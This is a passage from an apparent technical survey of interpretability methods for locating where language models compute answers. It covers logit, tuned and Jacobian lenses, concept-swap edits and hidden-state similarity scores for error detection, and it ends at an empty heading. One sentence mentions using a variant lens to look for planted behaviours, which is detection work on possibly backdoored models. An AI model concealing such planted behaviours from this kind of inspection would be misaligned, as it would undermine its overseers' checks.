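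Pythia's early readouts also match the final output more often than a fixed guess would. "The" makes up only 4% to 5% of the text, while about 20% of the common words that ranked first after layer 1 were also the final prediction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, however, Gurnee and colleagues removed b_l from the tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the lens's readouts in the first 33 layers became almost identical to the logit lens's. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in those layers therefore came from b_l, a vector that is the same for every prompt.

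Belrose and colleagues found some evidence for gradual refinement that doesn't depend on a lens. In Pythia 6.9B, each layer's update pointed at least slightly in a direction that improves the final prediction in 95% or more of cases. But the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05, and an update can improve the prediction without the model representing any particular word as a candidate.

This matters most when a plot compares only two answers. "Sydney" is probably more common in text than "Canberra", so a translator with no information about the question would rank it higher. A lead for "Sydney" at layer 3 may reflect only how often people write about the two cities. Running the lens on unrelated prompts would show whether "Sydney" has the same lead.

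### Reading the outcome too early

The main objection to the tuned lens concerns the same training target that protects it from learning the true answers. Training favours any translator that predicts the final output, even if it does so before the model has computed that output. The worked example shows how. After layer 2, Canberra leads with a probability of 0.60, and layer 3 then adds (0.2, 1.8), which puts Sydney ahead. We can compare three readings of the swapped layer 2 by their two-way KL divergence from the model's final output:

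| Reading of layer 2 | Scores (Canberra, Sydney) | Canberra's probability | Distance from final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0.8, 1.2) | 0.40 | 0.09 bits |
| Translator that undoes the swap | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.40 bits |
| The same translator with b_2 = (0.2, 1.8) | (1.4, 2.6) | 0.23 | 0 bits |

The second reading is the correct one, but it has the highest loss on this prompt. The third reading has no loss because it includes the update that layer 3 has yet to make, and it moves the crossover from layer 3 to layer 2.

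A real b_l is the same for every text, so it could do this only if the later layers favoured "Sydney" on most prompts. The matrix A_l can be more selective. If the hidden state contains a feature marking the text as about Australia, A_l can turn that feature directly into a higher score for "Sydney".

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason in their 2024 study of translation. They wanted to see whether the English word "flower" appears in the layers before the Chinese 花, and expected a lens trained on the Chinese output to "optimize away" the English step. Gurnee and colleagues later observed this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the two-step question about Mars, the tuned lens ranked the answer, "red", first from layer 38 onward, about 20 layers before the logit lens gave anything readable. In some layers the tuned lens also ranked intermediate words, but below predictions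 of the output.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which intermediate concept the model should compute. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens. It found almost none on the word-association and poetry prompts, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. But in the same model, the tuned lens predicted the final output best at every depth. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the method mainly shows what a model is likely to predict, and may hide the steps that lead to the prediction.

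The translators can distort the trace of a wrong answer in either direction. If the model regularly gives the largest city instead of the capital, they can learn this pattern and show "Sydney" too early. If the model usually gets capitals right and fails only on Australia, they may learn to produce capitals. The lens could then show "Canberra" in the middle layers even if the model never computed it, and it would look as if the model had found the right answer and then lost it.

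The translators are trained to match the model's final output, but their readouts sometimes differ from it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested models on sequences from a random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. The tuned lens's middle-layer readouts were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was. Similarly, Belrose and colleagues found that when three models were given misleading examples, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell. Either the later layers make a good intermediate result worse, or the translators smooth out errors that those layers make.

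### How far the causal tests answer the objection

Causal basis extraction answers one version of the objection. If the lens predicted "Sydney" from a coincidental pattern that the model ignores, removing that pattern would change the lens's prediction but not the model's. Belrose and colleagues found no direction whose removal had this effect at the layer they tested in Pythia 410M.

But the test doesn't show when the model computes its answer. Suppose again that a feature at layer 10 marks the text as about Australia. Removing the feature changes the lens's output, because the translator uses it to predict "Sydney". Removing it also changes the model's final output, because later layers use it to retrieve a city. So the feature passes the test even though the model hasn't yet computed "Sydney" at layer 10. Stimulus-response alignment has the same weakness, since both outputs would move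 away from "Sydney".

Gupta and colleagues tested timing more directly by copying the hidden state at the last position from a question about sentiment into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they copied an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied a later one. In three of the four models, this change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the change too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, held one of the top ranks. The match in the other three models is good evidence that the lens can show when a model settles on a type of answer. The experiment did not test the separate step in which a model chooses the wrong option among A, B, C and D.

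Results are less favourable for steering, which adds a vector to a hidden state to push the model towards a chosen answer. Billa compared lenses on five kinds of prompts, including arithmetic, geography and word opposites. The tuned lens made the right answers readable two to five layers earlier than the logit lens. But in Gemma-2-2B, steering worked mainly in late layers, where some of the right answers were already readable with the logit lens. In four of the five kinds of prompts, the layer where the logit lens was most accurate was also the best or nearly the best layer for steering. Steering may therefore have little effect in the extra layers where the tuned lens makes answers readable. The answer could still be present in those layers, because steering tends to work where the hidden state already lines up with the output step.

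The problem may be worse on questions that need more inference. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, a probe could read a conversation partner's expertise long before that information affected the output. The paper suggests but does not test that this delay grows with how much the model has to infer rather than read in the prompt.

Suppose the tuned lens first puts "Sydney" ahead at layer 12 and the logit lens does so at layer 20. The model may have computed the answer by layer 12 in a form the logit lens can't decode, or the translator may have predicted it from information about Australia. To find out, a researcher could copy the last position's hidden state at layer 12 into a run on "The capital of Japan is". If the model then answers "Sydney", the copied state already contained the city. If it still answers "Tokyo", the model probably retrieves the city after layer 12, and the tuned lens showed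 it too early.

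## Reading a state by its average effect on later output: the Jacobian lens

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by a matrix before the model's output step. Researchers calculate this matrix by measuring how small changes to a hidden state alter the last layer, rather than training it to predict the answer. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

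### What a Jacobian measures

A derivative is the rate at which one number changes when another does. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives for a function with many inputs and many outputs. In a model with 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, the Jacobian from layer 10 to the last layer has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the last hidden state changes when the j-th number at layer 10 does. This rate holds for changes small enough that the relationship is close to a straight line.

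In the swapped version of the Australia example, layer 2 holds (0.8, 1.2), with Sydney's score first, and layer 3 restores the order and adds (0.2, 1.8). If we raise the second number at layer 2 by 0.01, the first number after layer 3 rises by 0.01 and the second stays the same. If we raise the first number instead, the second rises by 0.01 and the first stays the same. The rows of the Jacobian are therefore (0, 1) and (1, 0), and multiplying it by (0.8, 1.2) gives (1.2, 0.8), the correct reading of layer 2.

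The Jacobian undoes the swap but leaves out the fixed addition of (0.2, 1.8), because the derivative of a constant is zero. The lens therefore doesn't show Sydney ahead too early, which a tuned lens could do.

This protection is only partial. Suppose layer 3 instead raised Sydney's score in proportion to a feature that marks the text as being about Australia. The Jacobian would include that slope, and the lens could show "Sydney" before layer 3 had run.

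### Averaging over prompts and positions

A real model has a different Jacobian for every prompt, and a change at one position also affects later positions through attention. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of these:

J_l = E[ ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t) ]

Here h_(l,t) is the hidden state after layer l at position t. The average covers all positions t, every position t′ from t onward, and a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. The readout is

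JacobianLens(h_l) = softmax(Norm(J_l h_l) W_U)

If J_l is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore means assuming that a small change at layer l reaches the last layer unchanged.

Averaging removes effects that a feature has only in particular contexts. A feature for Australia might raise the score of "Sydney" in a question about capitals and the score of "kangaroo" in a text about animals. The average mostly keeps the effects these contexts share, perhaps a higher score for "Australia" itself.

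Using a fitted lens takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer, but fitting it takes far more computation. Each passage requires one forward pass, plus one backward pass (the calculation that produces derivatives) for each number in the hidden state, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. For hidden states of 2,560 numbers and a thousand passages, that is about 2.6 million backward passes, though software can run many at once. Fewer passages may be enough, since a lens fitted on only ten beat the logit and tuned lenses in Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

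### Words the model might say later

Researchers usually read the logit lens and the tuned lens as guesses at the next token. The Jacobian lens lists words that the hidden state, on average over many contexts, makes the model more likely to say now or later. A word can rank first even if the model never says it in that reply. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at a range of layers. It switched to "edly", the next piece of the word, only in the final layers.

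The margin between two answers is therefore harder to interpret with this lens. Canberra and Sydney are both relevant to a text about Australia's capital, so a lead for "Sydney" in the middle layers doesn't show that Sydney is the model's current answer.

The lens is more useful for questions that need an intermediate step. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppose a model answers "6" instead. If the lens shows "ant", the model probably identified the wrong animal. If it shows "spider", the mistake probably came later, when the model retrieved the number of legs. The margin between "8" and "6" could be the same in both cases.

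We could test the first diagnosis by replacing "ant" with "spider" in the hidden states and checking whether the answer becomes "8". Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the correct run, and the answer changed to "6". If neither animal appears in the lens, we can't tell from the trace which of the two mistakes occurred, because the lens misses some concepts.

A longer calculation has more intermediate results to check. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. If a model made its mistake in the multiplication, we would expect 21 to be followed by a wrong number instead of 42.

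### The layers where the readout makes sense

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100, so a layer's number is its depth as a percentage. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92%, they tend to contain words related to the task, and the same word often ranks first at consecutive positions. In the layers after that, the lens mainly shows the next token.

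Those boundaries come from statistics of the lens, so they could be a product of the method. The researchers ran a test that didn't use the lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", varying the mix from all of one country to all of the other. In early layers, the hidden state changed gradually with the mix. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. So the model's processing seems to change at that depth. The test doesn't rule out concepts in the earlier layers that the lens could name, and the paper leaves that question open.

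### Replacing one concept with another

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a lens vector, the direction in the hidden state that raises the token's score in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues use these vectors to exchange one concept for another. Let V be a matrix with the two tokens' vectors as its columns, and let c = V⁺h be the amounts of each that best fit the hidden state h (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V). The edited state is

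h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ switches the two amounts. If the state contains 3 units of the "spider" vector and 0.5 of the "ant" vector, the edit removes 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 of "ant". The rest of the hidden state stays the same.

In the first experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped its choice for an item outside its ten most likely answers, and the new item entered the top five in 88% of trials. This high rate is partly expected, because the method picks directions by their effect on the model's output.

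In a second version of the experiment, the researchers built a separate vector for each concept from the model's hidden states on prompts of the form "Tell me about {concept}", and split it into two parts. The first part was the closest approximation to the vector they could find by adding positive amounts of 16 lens vectors. It therefore lies in the J-space, the set of all points that a small number of lens vectors, usually 25 or fewer, can produce in this way. The first part contained only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance, but swapping it put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials. Swapping the second part, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

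The two-step questions are stronger evidence because the answer is a different word from the swapped concept. Across 50 questions, swapping the intermediate concept made the answer that matches the new concept the model's top choice in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the "spider" swap worked only because its vector overlaps with the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

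The researchers split the vectors for intermediate concepts in the same way. The J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and the rest of the vector changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, so most of the effect from the rest of the vector also passed through the J-space.

Swaps worked less often on a wider range of questions. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was already weak in the lens, and number words did worst. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a concept played no part in a mistake.

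A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens on both tasks. The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. For example, it continued a text with line breaks at about the right width, although no numbers appeared in the lens.

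It is unclear how much of an ordinary factual mistake the lens would show. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for likely output words, barely affected scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions but substantially lowered them on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. A question like the one about Australia's capital is closer to those in TriviaQA, but it needs only a single step of recall, and the paper counts such recall among the tasks that mostly bypass the J-space.

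### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. They counted an intermediate concept as found if it ranked among the top k words at one chosen position in any layer, and they combined the results over a range of k. The table shows how the lenses ranked on Sonnet 4.5.

| Lens | Source of its matrix | Finding intermediate concepts | Matching the model's next-token probabilities |
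|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity matrix | Second | Second at most depths |
| Tuned lens | Training on the model's final output | Third | First |
| Jacobian lens | Average measured effect | First | Third at most depths |

The Jacobian lens did modestly better than the logit lens on two-step questions and word associations, and outperformed it by more on translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. Its directions also had larger effects on the model. On the two-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction either of the other two lenses gave for that concept.

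This comparison counted a concept as found if a lens found it at any layer, so it shows which lens is best at finding concepts but not which is best at identifying the layer where they first appear. A lens that found "spider" only at 85% depth would score the same as one that found it at 40%. In the early part of the useful band, from about 38% to 58% depth, the Jacobian lens often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. From 62% onward, the lenses' readouts become increasingly similar.

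One likely reason the Jacobian lens predicts the next token poorly is that it leaves out a constant. Around a typical state h_0, the straight-line approximation to the later layers is

f(h) ≈ f(h_0) + J(h − h_0)

but the lens calculates only J h, and so drops f(h_0) − J h_0. For tracing a final answer, the logit lens may therefore be the better choice in late layers, with the Jacobian lens as a check on the steps that led there.

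### What the average keeps and loses

The average need not resemble the Jacobian of any single prompt. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show how the two can differ in four open models. They then break down how strongly the lens responds to a direction v in the hidden state:

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the effect of a small change along v on the last layer. The other two range from 0 to 1. ρ_τ(v) is high if the effect stays similar across later positions, as it might for the topic of a document, and low if it changes from word to word. ρ_c(v) is high if the effect is similar across different texts. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" changes what other features do, which makes their effects less consistent.

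Suppose a feature raises the score of "Sydney" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its effects have an average size of 2, but they cancel out, so ρ_c is zero and the lens doesn't respond to the feature. If a model's mistake on a prompt depends on a feature whose effect there differs from its average effect, the lens could miss the cause.

None of the three factors measures how much the hidden state varies along v. This helps explain how the J-space can have large effects on what Sonnet 4.5 says while accounting for at most 10% of the variance of its hidden states. The lens therefore doesn't describe the remaining 90% or more of that variance well.

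Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the lens to linear regression. Let f(h) be the average last-layer state from the current position onward. If hidden states followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would be

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of f(h) from h, so under this assumption, regressing f(h) on h would produce the same matrix as the Jacobian lens. This complicates the usual distinction between the two corrected lenses, that the Jacobian lens measures causes and the tuned lens learns correlations.

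Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from normally distributed, because a few of their values are much larger than the rest. The objection seems right, and the two lenses clearly differ in Sonnet 4.5. But some of that difference may come from their targets, since the tuned lens predicts only the next token while the Jacobian lens includes effects on later ones. An outside researcher whom Anthropic asked for a public review draws a similar conclusion from the paper's own tests, in which versions of the Jacobian lens limited to a single position were only slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts.

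Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. When they rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B using only the strongest 20% of pairs, their score for how widely the intermediate concepts appeared in the readouts rose from 18.7 to 22.1 on average over six tasks. But the score fell slightly on the two-step questions, from 16.6 to 16.4.

### Clearer readings from the early layers

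The noise in the first third of the network could mean either that the early layers contain no concepts with names or that the lens fails to read them. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the errors in their approximation grow with the distance to the last layer. The *R-lens*, introduced in a post on the Alignment Forum, tests this explanation by changing how derivatives pass back through the network. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant and simplifies the nonlinear parts of the MLP blocks, without changing the model's forward calculation.

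With these changes, concepts can appear at much earlier layers. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, and the Jacobian lens from layer 14. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens did not detect it at any layer. The R-lens recovered more concepts in every model tested except the smallest of each of the two types. Its advantage was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

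The post concludes that the early layers contain concepts the original lens misses, and its removal tests partly support this. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept usually reduced accuracy more than removing the direction from either of the other two lenses. With removal limited to the first half of the layers, this was true of every model except the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

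But those tests changed the hidden state at the second-to-last token of each prompt, so they don't cover the reading at "sushi" in layer 2. The "Japan" read there could be a general association with the word "sushi" that the model never uses for this question.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe and use to look for planted behaviours, adopts similar changes to the derivatives. It also replaces the single average with a weighted combination. For each layer, the method sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each one, and adds up the results:

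J_l⁺⁺ = w_1 J_(l,1) + … + w_8 J_(l,8)

The weights can be negative. Researchers fit them on questions that the model answers correctly and that have a known intermediate step, such as how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. This reintroduces some of the risk of a trained lens, because the fitting favours weights that make the right intermediate concept appear in the readout. With only eight weights per layer, though, the lens has little capacity to memorise facts such as which animal spins webs. A more realistic concern is that weights chosen on correct answers may work less well on the mistakes a trace is meant to explain.

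### Concepts it can't name, and outside checks

All these versions read out only single tokens. When the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the original lens could show only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried an extension called the template lens, which builds a vector for a whole word from the average hidden state just before the model would output it. Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. On 126 two-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the original lens did much worse on the longer concepts. However, the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

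The readout is also an unordered list. A list containing "Canberra", "Sydney" and "capital" doesn't show which city the model has linked to "capital", and we would need to know that to explain the mistake.

Several groups have now fitted the lens to open models. The outside reviewer's team reproduced several of the main experiments on Qwen3.6-27B using only 25 passages, and fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour using four passages. But on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well, which weakens the argument from timing for that model. The LessWrong post on GPT-2 small reported a failed replication. Other researchers have begun to build on the method. For example, *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses lens directions to measure a model's uncertainty.

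The reviewer recommends the lens more for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them, because its directions are noisy and nobody has yet measured its false positive rate well. The reviewer expects the noise to cause more trouble in swaps and removals than in readouts, because an edit along an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept in place and changes things unrelated to it. If replacing "ant" with "spider" fails to correct an answer, the model may have made its mistake elsewhere, or the edit may have missed part of the concept.

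## Comparing hidden states by distance: similarity curves and answer centroids

A lens can show only what lines up with words in the vocabulary. Researchers can also trace an answer by comparing hidden states with one another, without turning them into words. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

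In the three-layer example about Australia's capital, the hidden states were (0.5, 0.3), (1.2, 0.8) and (1.4, 2.6), where the first number is Canberra's score and the second is Sydney's. The cosine similarity is 0.999 between the first two states and 0.88, a turn of 28 degrees, between the last two. The sharpest turn therefore comes at layer 3, where Sydney overtakes Canberra. The similarity curve doesn't show which answer gained, however, because a 28-degree turn the other way would have given the same similarity and put Canberra far ahead.

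Researchers make four comparisons of this kind:

| A hidden state compared with | What a high similarity suggests |
|---|---|
| The state at the same position after the next layer | That layer barely changed the direction |
| The state at the same position after the last layer | The direction is already close to its final one |
| The states at the answer's other tokens, in the same layer | The model represents those tokens alike |
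| The average state of questions that share an answer, in the same layer | The state resembles those that lead to that answer |

Only the comparison with other questions' states refers to a particular answer, so only that one can follow "Canberra" and "Sydney" separately.

### An early result on question-answering models

Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, studied DistilBERT, a six-layer model that answers a question by marking a stretch of text in a given passage. For each answer longer than one token, they averaged the cosine similarity between every pair of its tokens at each layer.

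On SubjQA, a set of questions about customer reviews, the tokens were more alike when the model answered correctly, but only from layer 4 onward. The difference on the test questions was 0.11 at layer 4 and 0.13 at layers 5 and 6. On SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia passages, the test questions showed a clear difference only at layer 5, where it was 0.09.

The paper concludes that a wrong prediction "starts being erroneous at layer 4". The data support a weaker claim, that layer 4 is the first layer at which the two groups' averages reliably differ, and they support it on only one of the two test sets. An individual mistake could begin earlier or later. On SQuAD, the similarities were also of little use for predicting whether an answer was right. A small classifier that used only them had a macro F1 score (an average over the two classes) of 49%, while simple features such as the answer's length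 and its word overlap with the question gave 87%. On SubjQA, the similarities did better than the simple features, with 69% against 62%.

### Measuring the route through the layers

Later work follows the hidden state from layer to layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all the tokens in a reply at each layer, then measure how far this average moves and how much it turns:

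M_l = ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖

A_l = arccos( cos(h_l, h_(l+1)) )

The simpler of their two scores, CoE-R, combines these over a model's L layers:

CoE-R = (1/L) Σ_l ( M_l / M_total − A_l / A_total )

M_total and A_total are the distance and the angle between the first and last states. If the state moved in a straight line, the distance terms would add up to 1, and any detour makes the sum larger. In the Australia example, the route from layer 1 to layer 3 is 1.08 times the direct distance. The other score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow in a plane, with length M_l and angle A_l, and takes the length of the average arrow. This makes the score less sensitive to a single extreme value.

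In Qwen2-7B, the hidden-state paths of correct answers had longer detours and turned less than those of wrong answers. Wang and colleagues liken the detours to slow, deliberate thinking in people. The geometry doesn't support such a specific interpretation, since a question's topic or a reply's length could also change the path.

Both scores were tested on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, against ten other methods that need no labelled examples. These included the entropy of the output probabilities, the model's stated confidence and the agreement between several sampled replies. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the models.

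| Type of question | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Despite these gains, an AUROC of 0.64 is still closer to guessing than to perfect detection. The averages also include failures. For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.38, meaning it usually gave wrong answers higher scores than right ones.

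Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got equally uneven results in *D²HScore*, where they ran both CoE scores as baselines for their own method. On a version of Llama-8B trained to reason at length, CoE-C reached 0.95 on reading comprehension, only slightly above the 0.93 for plain output entropy. For a similar Qwen model on questions about scientific theorems, both CoE scores were close to 0.5.

Ding and colleagues also found that the tokens of correct replies were more spread out within a layer, whereas in DistilBERT the tokens of correctly answered questions were closer together. The two studies used different distance measures and very different tasks. DistilBERT marked a short phrase in a passage, while Ding and colleagues examined worked solutions to mathematics problems. Even so, we can't assume that tightly grouped tokens mean the same thing in every model and task.

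### Similarity to the final layer

Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, compare each layer with the last one. For every token of a reply, they calculate

s_l = cos(h_l, h_L)

and find the layer τ, from layer 10 onward, where the smoothed curve bends most sharply. A stability score is 1 minus the variance of s up to τ. A convergence score is the average rise per layer after τ. They expect a confident model to have a steady curve before the bend and a quick, direct climb after it.

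The convergence score can't distinguish a direct climb from a hesitant one. The rises after τ add up to s_L − s_τ, and s_L is always 1, because it compares the last state with itself. The formula therefore reduces to

convergence score = (1 − s_τ) / (L − τ)

which depends only on where the curve bends and how high it is there. A curve that wobbles after the bend gets the same score as one that climbs smoothly.

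Adding the two scores nevertheless worked well in tests on Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the largest Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the best baseline. On grade-school mathematics, it was 0.71, compared with 0.65. Several baselines need multiple sampled replies, while this method needs only one.

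The two scores are puzzlingly weak when used separately. For Qwen-7B on conversational questions, the stability score alone had an AUROC of 0.51 and the convergence score 0.47, but their sum had 0.77. Bu and colleagues say the two scores complement each other. A sum can do this much better than its parts if the noise in one offsets the noise in the other, but the gap is large enough to make an independent replication valuable.

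### Letting a network read the whole route

A similarity score reduces thousands of numbers to one and so discards the direction of each step. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, keep the direction. They attach a candidate answer to a question, run the model, and record the displacement

d_l = h_(l+1) − h_l

at every token and layer. An LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one item at a time, then goes through all the displacements and predicts whether the candidate is correct.

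They had first tried simpler measures on Llama-3.1-8B, such as the length of each step, how quickly that length changes and how sharply the route bends. Step length worked best, but none consistently matched the model's accuracy. The measures were even less consistent on Qwen2.5-14B.

The LSTM did much better. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, it averaged 79% accuracy on eight other datasets, compared with 70% for a linear probe on the middle layer. Over all nine datasets, it averaged 80%, while Llama itself scored 76% when the prompt included worked examples. But when trained on BoolQ instead, a set of yes-or-no questions, the LSTM averaged only 53% on the other datasets.

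The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 97% on BoolQ, which is suspicious because it is 12 points more than the one trained on BoolQ itself. Some regularity in the wording of the candidate answers might explain this. The LSTM also learns from the true answers, so it may have learned to answer some questions itself, like Billa's reading network for geography prompts.

Damirchi and colleagues argue that displacements work because they remove fixed information about the words and keep the updating process. Their own comparison, in which they trained the same LSTM on raw hidden states and tested it on other datasets, gives this mixed support. Displacements scored 7 points higher after training on OpenBookQA, raw states scored 4 points higher after training on ARC-Challenge, and the two were almost equal after training on ARC-Easy. The mixed result makes sense because each displacement is one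 layer's update to the residual stream, so a network that reads them in order can add them up and recover everything except the starting vector.

The order of the steps seemed to matter. After training on ARC-Challenge, the LSTM averaged 79% on other datasets, while a network given the same displacements without their order averaged 73%. Using only the last token, as most traces do, gave 74%. The method produces a single verdict for all tokens and layers, so it doesn't show where a wrong answer departs from a right one. The paper leaves that for future work.

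### Why similarity curves mislead

Two hidden states may have a high cosine similarity for reasons unrelated to the question. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. If we add a third number of 50 to both, their similarity rises to 0.9996. The outlier dimensions that distort the logit lens have this effect on real hidden states, and can make the states for two unrelated questions look nearly identical. A similarity of 0.95 therefore means little until we know how similar the states for unrelated questions are at the same layer.

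Later layers can also add much the same vector on every prompt, which moves every hidden state towards its final direction as depth increases, whether the answer is right or wrong. Hidden states at neighbouring layers tend to be similar simply because each state is the previous one plus an update. In the plots by Bu and colleagues, most tokens reach a high similarity between neighbouring layers early on, keep it through the middle of the network and often lose some of it in the last few layers. Someone who looked only at a trace of a wrong answer could easily mistake that late drop for the error.

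A small change in direction can also have a large effect. Suppose layer 8 changes a state from (10, 0) to (10, 0.1), a cosine similarity of 0.99995. If layer 9 adds 200 times the second number to Sydney's score, the change raises that score by 20. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves that for any set of distinct labelled inputs, there is a model with perfect accuracy whose accuracy falls to zero if you remove the layer that changes the state's direction least. That layer's change can be arbitrarily small.

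Milder versions occur in real models. Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. Removing layers that changed the hidden state's direction more tended to reduce accuracy more, but the correlation was moderate in Pythia (0.46 in absolute value), weak in Mistral (0.23) and weakest in OLMo (0.15). Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes the hidden state's direction, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average.

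They also report that cosine similarity ranked a layer wrongly in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the problem, because they ranked 28 layers and counted even a slightly misplaced layer as wrong. A random ordering would misplace a layer about 96% of the time. Their figure for substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative.

Removing a layer gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, and this disruption may cause some of the lost accuracy. But the experiment still shows that a flat stretch in a similarity curve can contain a layer the answer depends on.

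Similarity scores can also reflect the subject of a question instead of the error. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, fed Llama-3.1-8B scripted right and wrong answers and measured the volume that the tokens' hidden states span. For the largest errors, the AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on historical dates and 0.53 on counting words. When they mixed the three subjects, the AUROC fell to 0.57, because the scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Comparing each answer with slightly altered versions of itself raised the AUROC on the mixed set to 0.96, even for the smallest errors. This correction is easy to apply to numbers, by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 5, but would be harder to apply to an answer such as "Sydney".

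*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering 22 detection methods, including the cosine distance between the hidden states at 60% and 85% depth. On two datasets where the models wrote their own replies, this measure and all the others that need no labels performed close to chance. Some trained probes reached about 0.91 on one of the datasets. A probe on the differences between layers did about as well as one on a single layer's state.

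### Answer centroids

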